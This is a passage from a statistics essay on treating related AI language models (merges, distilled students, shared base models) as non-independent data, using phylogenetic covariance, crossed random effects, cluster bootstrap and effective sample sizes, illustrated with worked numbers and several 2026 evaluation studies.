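*Continuous Trait Evolution*, a tutorial for the software package PhyloNetworks, calculates the covariance matrix for six species, two of which descend from a hybrid. The hybrid inherited 70 percent from one parent and 30 percent from the other. When it formed, each parent had a variance of 8.2, and their covariance was 2.0. The hybrid's variance was therefore 0.49 × 8.2 + 0.09 × 8.2 + 0.42 × 2.0, or 5.6. Its two descendants then evolved over a further branch length of 3.0, which raised the variance of each to 8.6. The other four species have a variance of 11.2, although all six are equally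 far from the root.

Merging two models does not change the covariance between them. Two unrelated bases remain uncorrelated after someone merges their derivatives, and only the merged model and its descendants are related to both. The effective sample size would therefore not fall to one even if merging connected nearly all models on Hugging Face in a single graph, which Laufer and colleagues suggest could happen as merging becomes more popular.

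### An equal merge of two unrelated models

Suppose A and B are unrelated, their scores have the same variance σ², and M is an equal merge whose score is the average of theirs. The variance of M is σ²/4 + σ²/4, or half of σ². Its covariance with A is also σ²/2, so the correlation between them is

(σ²/2)/√(σ² × σ²/2) = 1/√2 = 0.71.

The correlation with B is the same.

M adds no information if both parents have scores, even though it is not a copy of either. If A scores 60 and B scores 70, M must score 65. The matrix C then has no inverse, so the regression cannot run until the analyst removes M. An analyst who treated the three models as independent would get the same average as from A and B alone, but would report a variance of σ²/3 instead of the true σ²/2, making the standard error 18 percent too small.

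If M's developer trains it further, M changes independently of its parents. The difference between M and its parents' average, divided by the square root of the new branch length, is then an additional independent contrast. This contrast helps to estimate how fast a trait changes or whether two traits change together. It still does not help to estimate the average over models in general, because its expected value is zero whatever that average is.

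If merging averages the parents' scores, M's variance is half that of an ordinary model. When neither parent has a score, M alone therefore provides as much information about the mean as two independent models.

### A teacher missing from the tree

Distillation can distort a correlation if the tree shows only the student's base. Suppose a fifth model, E, joins the four invented models from earlier. Its developer started from Base 1 and distilled Base 2 into it, so E inherited half from each. E then changed by a further branch length of 1. It scores 65 in mathematics and 85 in programming.

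Estimated from their fine-tunes, Base 1 scores 61 in mathematics and 79 in programming, and Base 2 scores 71 and 89. The midpoint is 66 and 84, so E scores 1 point lower than expected in mathematics and 1 point higher in programming. This is a small trade-off between the skills, like the ones between siblings. If the tree places E under Base 1 alone, the expected scores are 61 and 79, and E appears to have gained 4 points in mathematics and 6 in programming through fine-tuning.

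| Share of E inherited from Base 1 | Correlation of the contrasts |
|---|---|
| E left out | 0.47 |
| 50 percent | 0.40 |
| 70 percent | 0.48 |
| 100 percent (the tree) | 0.69 |

An analyst who leaves the teacher out of the tree attributes its advantage in both subjects to fine-tuning, which raises the correlation. Adding the teacher fixes this only if the analyst knows how much the student inherited from it. Unlike the proportions in a merge, this share isn't chosen by the developer, and it could differ between mathematics and programming, so the analyst should try several values, as with branch lengths.

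### Why merged models may not average their parents' scores

Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their benchmark scores, because a score is not a simple sum of the weights. The changes that two developers made to the same base can complement each other, or they can interfere and leave the merged model worse than both parents.

VIDRAFT, a South Korean company, merged two 27-billion-parameter models, one of them trained for reasoning. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parents scored 71.0 and 74.0 percent on the science test ARC-Challenge, a midpoint of 72.5, while a simple merge scored 75.0. The merged model beat both parents on seven of nine benchmarks, but on six of those by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On MMLU, it scored exactly at the parents' midpoint.

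The company also used an automated search that tried many merging proportions and kept those that performed well. The resulting merge scored 77.9 on ARC-Challenge and beat both parents on eight of the nine benchmarks. Such a search favours merges that score above their parents' average, and people who merge models by hand probably also publish their better attempts. A statistical model that assumes merging has no average effect on scores is therefore likely to be wrong for released merges.

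The search used different proportions in different parts of the network, so no single γ describes the result. Teo and colleagues allow the proportions to differ between traits. They also allow each reticulation to add a fixed shift, which can put a hybrid outside its parents' range, or extra random variance. A single set of scores is not enough to separate a shift from random variance at every merge, so they suggest assuming that all merges have the same variance.

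Even one shift can be hard to detect. In the tutorial's simulations of six species, the hybrid's descendants received a shift of 5. One analysis estimated the shift at 4.9 (p = 0.02), and another at 4.6 (p = 0.10). A researcher would need many merges of different parents to estimate what merging usually adds to a score.

Teo and colleagues suggest that a trait controlled by a single gene should take one parent's value, with probability γ, instead of the average of the parents' values. Vocabulary size may behave this way, since a merged model normally uses one parent's tokenizer. For an equal merge of unrelated parents, the variance of such a trait stays at σ² and its correlation with each parent is 0.5.

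### When a tree is good enough

Morley, Lehmberg and Kong (2026), in *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios*, tested what happens when biologists ignore reticulation. They simulated 1,000 networks, each with ten species and one to three reticulations, and simulated traits evolving on them by Brownian motion at five rates. Each reticulation had a 10 percent chance of adding a sudden jump to the trait. They then analysed the traits on an otherwise correct tree that kept only the larger contributor at each reticulation. As a control, they used traits simulated on ordinary trees.

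The analysis had to choose between Brownian motion, which was always correct, and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, which adds a pull towards an optimum. It chose wrongly for 21 percent of the traits from networks and 7 percent of those from trees. The error rate was about 50 percent when there was at least one jump. More reticulations and more equal contributions from the parents also made errors more common. Averaging moves branches that appear separate towards the middle, which looks like a pull towards an optimum. A set of AI models with many merges could therefore appear to be converging on a standard that no developer was aiming for.

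Estimated rates of change were also unreliable. For true rates between 0.1 and 2.0, the mean error was +1.88 on networks and −0.51 on trees. Without jumps, reticulation tended to make the estimates too low, because averaging removes variation, as in the equal merge. Jumps had the opposite, larger effect. Some simulated jumps were up to 20 times the rate parameter, so the average overestimate may not apply when jumps are smaller.

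Estimates of ancestral values were much less affected. They were less precise on networks, but on average only slightly less accurate. Morley and colleagues conclude that a tree is often adequate for this purpose. They recommend a network when traits change quickly, splits follow each other closely, there are several reticulations or jumps, parents contribute equally, or hybrids start their own lineages. By these criteria, a tree should be adequate for a collection with a few lightly distilled models, but not for one with many equal merges. However, the simulations did not test regression slopes, so they do not show that a tree is adequate for estimating the correlation between two benchmarks.

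### Borrowing between cultures

Anthropologists and linguists have argued about this problem for much longer, because societies borrow from their neighbours as well as inheriting from their ancestors. They call it Galton's problem. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates it with the finding that languages with more speakers tend to have more speech sounds. The correlation looks strong worldwide, but within large regions the trends are weak, and some are negative. Either common descent or contact between neighbours could produce this pattern, and a family tree accounts only for descent.

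*Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* simulated borrowing between languages and found that realistic amounts of it did little damage to the shapes of the inferred trees. The estimated dates of splits were slightly less reliable and tended to be too recent, as expected if borrowing makes two languages look more closely related than they are. For models, this is another reason to trust an inferred tree's shape more than its branch lengths.

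Whether phylogenetic methods find a correlation between borrowed traits depends on how the traits spread. In *Comparative methods for studying cultural trait evolution* (2006), Nunn and colleagues used a simulation to test independent contrasts under different amounts of borrowing. *Is horizontal transmission really a problem for phylogenetic comparative methods?* (2010) extended that simulation. When societies borrowed two unrelated traits separately, phylogenetic methods correctly found no correlation.

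Borrowing both traits from the same neighbour is harder to handle, because the traits then spread together even though neither influences the other. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* warns that ignoring such links between traits may bias an analysis. Distillation resembles this case because a student usually learns mathematics and programming from the same teacher at the same time, as model E did. The reassuring result for separate borrowing therefore does not apply to distillation.

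### When nobody knows the network

The simplest response is to leave out models known to have several parents. Leaving out a merged model loses no information about an average if its parents have scores. It also removes little data when such models are rare, and Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. Removing distilled models is harder because developers do not always name the teacher models, and a strict rule might exclude most recent models if training on synthetic data counts as distillation.

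Another option is to replace the tree with a matrix of measured similarities, K. With Pagel's λ, the covariance of the errors becomes σ²[λK + (1 − λ)I], where I is the matrix for independent models. Geneticists do something like this with relatedness calculated from genomes. *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes* shows that the covariance matrix from a tree is a special case of the geneticists' matrix, in which one tree describes all the relationships. Hibbins and colleagues (2023) built a matrix from many gene trees instead of one species tree and, in simulations, estimated rates of change much more accurately than standard methods.

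A similarity matrix K can account for merging, distillation and shared data even when none of them is documented. But a K computed from models' outputs, like a tree built from behaviour, does not separate similarities that models inherited from those they developed independently. Computing K from weights avoids this problem but misses the effects of distillation and shared training text.

Crossed random effects use records instead of measurements. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect for the model's base, an effect for its teacher, an effect for its training data and a remainder:

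y = μ + b + t + d + e.

The base and teacher effects are crossed because students of one teacher can have different bases, and derivatives of one base can have different teachers. Two models with different bases but the same teacher have a covariance equal to the variance of the teacher effect.

A few popular teachers can reduce the effective sample size considerably. In an invented example, a researcher tests 20 models, made by distilling each of two teachers into each of ten bases. The total variance of 100 consists of 60 from the base, 20 from the teacher and 20 from the remainder. The variance of the mean is

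60/10 + 20/2 + 20/20 = 17,

which gives an effective sample size of 100/17, or 5.9. An analyst who ignored the teachers would count their 20 units as part of the remainder and calculate 60/10 + 40/20 = 8, for an effective sample size of 12.5. More bases would not solve the problem. With only two teachers, the effective sample size can never exceed 10.

The method works only if the records are good and the effects are crossed. If every base had its own teacher, no analysis could separate the two effects. Two teachers are also too few to estimate how much teachers vary. A merged model belongs partly to each parent's group. A multiple-membership model handles this by giving an equal merge of two parents half of each parent's effect. This is the same averaging rule as in the network, and it is equally uncertain whether scores follow it.

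For most collections, researchers can reasonably start by analysing the models with a single known parent, then add the others with crossed effects for whatever the developers have disclosed. A similarity matrix is most useful for checking whether the records have missed any relationships. If it changes the result, the researcher still has to work out whether the similar models share a source or were only built with the same aim.

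## How published evaluations handle related models

Researchers who draw conclusions across many models tend to use simpler methods than phylogenetic regression. Some count every model separately. Others keep one model per family, drop one family at a time, compare relatives only with each other, or resample relatives as a group. The suitable method depends on whether the study compares named models, estimates an average over models in general, or tests whether two traits are related.

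### Counting every model

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families on stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The model had to predict where the owner thinks the object is. An ordinary regression on parameter count, amount of training text and instruction tuning, with no term for family or base model, explained 44 percent of the variance in accuracy. Only parameter count had a significant effect, and each tenfold increase added about 8 percentage points (standard error 2).

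Trott and colleagues also report that, averaged over the models, using the word "thinks" in the final sentence shifted answers by −1.6 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.43. They calculated this error by dividing the standard deviation by √41, which assumes 41 independent observations.

Shared ancestry probably has a limited effect here, because the 41 models include many different bases. Some bases do appear several times, such as OLMo 2 13B, which is in the sample as a base model and in more than one instruction-tuned version. In a hypothetical sample where every base appeared three times as exact copies, the correct standard errors would be √3 times as large. The average would still be about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and the effect of size about 2.3.

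Similarity within families could matter more, because a developer's models may share training text and methods even when each size has its own pretraining run. If the five families were the only independent observations, the standard error of the average would be about 1.2, too large to rule out an average of zero. This problem affects the estimated effect of size less, because three of the families include several sizes. Fitting a separate intercept for each family would show whether larger models also do better than smaller ones in the same family.

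Counting every model uses all the data and is correct for comparing named models, but it does not correct for shared ancestry when the conclusion is about models in general. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which covers ten models, is more cautious. Both Qwen models were among the least sensitive to prompt wording on one test, and both Gemma models were among the most sensitive on another. The paper presents these patterns only as a description of a convenience sample and does not separate family effects from differences in training.

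### Keeping one model per family

Keeping one model per family is most useful for averages because it prevents a large family from dominating them. But it discards every comparison between models in the same family, and those comparisons often provide most of the evidence on whether two traits change together. Names are also an unreliable guide to ancestry, as with Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5.

Keeping only the highest scorer in each family makes a popular base model look stronger just because more people fine-tuned it. If the scores of a base's derivatives have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten is on average 4.6 points above the family mean, and the best of 100 is 7.5 points above it. Choosing a random member or averaging the family avoids this bias.

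Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used this kind of selection to check their reported finding that more capable models make worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse. Their tests included a strategy game and measles cases in the United States before the vaccine. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated its rank correlation with forecast accuracy, so a negative correlation means that more capable models forecast worse.

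The 28 models in the main analysis come from seven developers. Two of the Mistral entries are the same saved model, and two Grok entries differ only in a reasoning setting. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on smaller sets of models.

| Models included | Number | Game: correlation (p) | Measles at 16 weeks: correlation (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | −0.42 (0.025) | −0.40 (0.036) |
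| All except Google's | 25 | −0.35 (0.084) | significant, value not listed |
| All except Mistral's | 25 | significant, value not listed | −0.20 (0.34) |
| Most capable from each release group | 16 | −0.68 (0.004) | −0.53 (0.034) |
| Least capable from each release group | 16 | −0.55 (0.026) | −0.32 (0.23) |
| Most capable from each developer | 7 | −0.54 (0.22) | −0.86 (0.014) |

Each of the 16 release groups contains models that a developer released together, such as GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, which may or may not share a base model. Keeping only the most capable model from each group reduced the sample from 28 models to 16, but both correlations became stronger. Merrill and colleagues also drew one model at random from each group 10,000 times. The correlation was negative for both tests in every draw, so its sign doesn't depend on which model represents a group. But every draw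 used the same 16 groups, so the result doesn't measure how much the correlations might differ in another 16 groups.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

Merrill and colleagues also repeated the analysis with each developer left out in turn. The sign never reversed, and the game result remained significant in five of the seven cases and the measles result in three. Leaving out one developer at a time protects against a finding that depends on a single developer, and each analysis discards little data. The method suits averages and correlations, but only as a check. Each p-value is still calculated as if the remaining models were independent, and the seven analyses share most of their models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be.

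Researchers can also test a prediction method by leaving model families out of its training data. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends models for a task. Its developers trained one version without any modern model families, then tested it on those families. For Yi and Granite, whose performance resembles that of older models, the quality of the recommendations fell by no more than 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell more for other families, so a system that works well on one unfamiliar family may not work well on another.

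Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, used a similar check on languages, which are also related by descent. Across 29 languages, models' translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of a large web archive. The correlation was 0.84 without the ten Indo-European languages and 0.86 among those ten alone. Finding the same relation within a language family and outside it is much stronger evidence than the full correlation alone.

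### Comparing relatives with one another

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether the game result held among models from the same developer. Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation was −0.80. A permutation test, which shuffles the capability scores among the models many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong, gave a p-value of 0.008.

Among five Anthropic models, the correlation was −0.82, with a p-value of 0.13. The paper describes this as the lowest p-value possible with five models, but its formula for the minimum, 2/N!, gives 0.017. Two of the five models have the same capability score, which raises the minimum to 0.033. The result is therefore only weak evidence from a small sample.

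Testing models separately within each developer removes whatever all of that developer's models have in common, but discards the differences between developers. It suits questions about whether two traits are related. A regression can do the same for all the models at once by giving each developer its own intercept. Adding these intercepts strengthened the correlation from −0.51 to −0.76 on the four game quantities most likely to decline.

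The paper calls each developer's models a lineage, but the OpenAI group runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and probably includes several pretraining runs. Some of the ten models may share a base and others may not. The permutation test treats them all as interchangeable, so its p-value could still be too small.

Merrill and colleagues came closer to a comparison within lineages. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on 100 simulated epidemics that ended in a sudden decline. Instruction tuning made the forecast error at least ten times as large in 41 percent of epidemics for the 70B model and 63 percent for the 405B model. These results are informative about those two base models, but two are too few to establish what instruction tuning does to models in general.

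### Resampling whole clusters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the data, with replacement, and recording how much the result changes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for texts written by several people. The cluster bootstrap samples people and keeps all of each person's texts. The hierarchical bootstrap, which is more conservative, also samples from each person's texts. With related models, each lineage replaces a person.

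M-GATE tested 53 models in 82 configurations, because many models ran with more than one reasoning setting. The correlation between detecting grammatical errors and translating well was 0.56, with a 95 percent interval of 0.44 to 0.71. Burkert and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling the 53 models instead of the 82 configurations, so different settings of the same model did not count as independent samples.

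This method keeps all the data, accounts for dependence within each cluster, and suits both averages and correlations. But it treats the clusters as independent of each other. M-GATE counts GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, and each version of Claude Opus from 4.5 to 4.8 as separate models, though some of these may share a base. Resampling the 13 developers would be stricter, but 13 clusters are too few for the method to be reliable.

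### Why cluster methods need many clusters

Cluster methods estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters. Suppose there are G clusters of equal size with averages ȳ_g, and the analyst estimates the variance of the overall mean ȳ as

Σ(ȳ_g − ȳ)²/G².

On average this is only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, because the cluster averages are closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With few clusters the estimate also varies a lot from sample to sample, and the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors does not account for this. If the cluster averages follow a normal distribution, a test at the nominal 5 percent level has the following false-positive rates.

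| Clusters | False positives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

These figures are for the simplest case. *GYROval* cites the econometricians Cameron and Miller for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. Its rate of 8 to 12 percent for panels of 11 to 20 models is slightly higher than this calculation gives. Unequal cluster sizes can make the problem worse, and lineages often differ greatly in size.

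*GYROval* avoids the problem by using its 225 scenarios as the clusters and treating its 20 models as a fixed panel. Most of the models answered each scenario 30 times, with almost identical answers. Counting such a model's 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Clustering by scenario corrects this, but it can't show how other models would behave.

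In M-GATE's language analysis, resampling 29 individual languages gave an interval of 0.73 to 0.94 for the correlation with web text, while resampling 15 language groups gave a narrower one, 0.77 to 0.92. Clustering usually widens an interval. The narrowing could be genuine, because the Indo-European languages alone cover almost the whole range of web shares, but it could also come from having only 15 clusters, one of which contains a third of the languages.

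In the simple case, the analyst can restore the 5 percent rate by dividing by G(G − 1) instead of G² and taking the threshold from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With four clusters, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.18 standard errors. Small-sample corrections are only approximate for regressions with unequal clusters. Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when clusters are few.

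A bootstrap can also fail when all the observations agree. If every answer is correct, for example, every resample scores 100 percent and the confidence interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling. This prevents a zero-width interval but does not make up for missing clusters.

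Permutation tests don't need a large sample, but the analyst has to shuffle the right units. If a trait is the same throughout each lineage, such as parameter count, the analyst should shuffle it among whole lineages. If it varies within them, such as instruction tuning, the analyst can shuffle the labels within each lineage. When whole lineages are shuffled and there are four of them, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for a correlation is 2/4!, or 0.083, so the result can't be significant at the 5 percent level.

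### Checking a study of 23 models

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studied how 23 open models represent moral concepts internally. It groups the models into four families and ten lineages: six sizes of Qwen3, one Llama 3.1, one Llama 4 and two sizes of gpt-oss. Each lineage contains up to three models: a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version fine-tuned only for safety. Of the 23 models, 14 are Qwen3 models.

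A quick sensitivity check is to repeat a significance test with the number of lineages, and then the number of families, in place of the number of models. As an invented example, suppose two traits had a correlation of 0.6 across the 23 models. The test statistic is r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], where r is the correlation and n is the number of observations.

| Units counted | n | p-value | 95% interval for the correlation |
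|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 | 0.002 | 0.25 to 0.81 |
| Lineages | 10 | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| Families | 4 | 0.4 | −0.85 to 0.99 |

The same check can be applied to averages that Li and colleagues report. They measured how much each model's internal representations of opposing concepts overlap. A positive value means that the model fails to separate the concepts. For care and harm, the mean was 0.31 and the standard deviation was 0.38. This mean differs clearly from zero with 23 independent observations (p < 0.001) and with ten (p = 0.03), but not with four (p = 0.2). For authority and subversion, the mean was 0.65 and the standard deviation was 0.26, which would be significant even with four (p = 0.02). We can therefore be more confident that language models in general fail to separate authority from subversion than that they fail to separate care from harm.

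Counting lineages also helps avoid overcounting exceptions. Of the 23 models, only gpt-oss-120b and its safety-tuned version separated all five pairs of concepts. They belong to the same lineage, so they count as one exception.

Replacing n is only a rough guide, because it leaves the correlation at 0.6. The correlation between lineage averages might be quite different, and siblings might show the opposite relation, as in the four-model example. The right n also depends on the traits. The 23 models provide 22 independent contrasts: 13 within lineages, six between sizes in the same family and three between families. If both traits change during fine-tuning, all 22 can be informative, and ten may be too low a value for n. If one trait is parameter count, the 13 contrasts within lineages contain no information about its effect.

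Li and colleagues also compared 21 saved versions of Qwen3-8B from a single training run. Across these versions, a measure of how closely the model's internal organisation matched human moral judgements explained 86 percent of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. Each version inherits nearly everything from the one before, so any two measures that change steadily could give a similar figure. Li and colleagues point out that both measures reversed direction late in training, which is better evidence of a link than the 86 percent, though it still comes from only one run.

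### A full analysis in order

A study that wants more than a quick check can proceed as follows.

1. **State the question.** A comparison of named models needs only a paired test across items. The remaining steps are for averages and relations across models.
2. **Record the lineages.** List each model's base, any other parents and the evidence for them. Mark uncertain cases before looking at the results.
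3. **Choose a covariance.** A random effect for each base is enough for a two-level tree. Add a family effect if a developer's base models may be alike, and a network or crossed effects for merged and distilled models.
4. **Estimate its strength.** Do this separately for each trait, and report how uncertain the estimate is.
5. **Fit the model.** For a relation between traits, plot the contrasts and estimate separate slopes within and between lineages.
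6. **Vary the tree.** Move the uncertain models, change the branch lengths, and try both treating a developer's bases as independent and treating them as related.
7. **Report the effective count.** Give the number of models and lineages, the correlation within lineages, and the effective sample size for the quantity the study estimates.

The design of Li and colleagues shows which of these steps matter most for an average. If we assume, for illustration, that siblings have a correlation of 0.8 and the ten lineages are independent, the effective sample size for the mean is about 11. With only ten lineages, an estimate of 0.8 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.94, but across this range the effective sample size falls only from 14 to 10.

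The assumption about families matters more. If different lineages in the same family also have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size drops to about 5.5. To improve on this, the researcher needs better information about how Qwen3's sizes are related, or models from more families.

Evaluations should also state which data an effective count comes from, because the count varies by benchmark. For the same 17 models, Bugaud reports participation ratios of 2.86, 3.59 and 2.49 on three benchmarks.

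### When the tested models are the whole population

A study that includes every model of interest needs no correction for shared ancestry if it only describes those models or compares named ones. When survey statisticians sample n members of a population of N, they multiply the variance of the mean by 1 − n/N, which is zero when they have measured the whole population.

Some papers limit their claims to what they tested. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) states that its confidence intervals apply to the tested configuration and not to a population of models. Trott and colleagues also limit their claims to the 41 models they observed, but this makes their p-value for model size hard to interpret. If those models were the entire population, the only uncertainty in the slope across them would come from the test items. A test that treats the models as a random sample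 makes sense only if the conclusion extends to other models.

The objection is weakest when a study tries to explain a pattern or predict how new models will behave. Biologists who have measured every living species in a group still need the evolutionary tree to work out what produced a pattern, because a single event in an ancestor counts as one case however many descendants they measure. Likewise, if only a few developers made the large models, a complete survey of today's models could show that larger models are safer without showing that size is the reason.

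The set of available models also changes quickly. Merrill and colleagues could not add several older open models because the hosting services they used no longer offered them. A company choosing among today's models can treat that set as fixed, but a company that wants a rule for choosing next year's models has to account for how few separate base models the rule is derived from.
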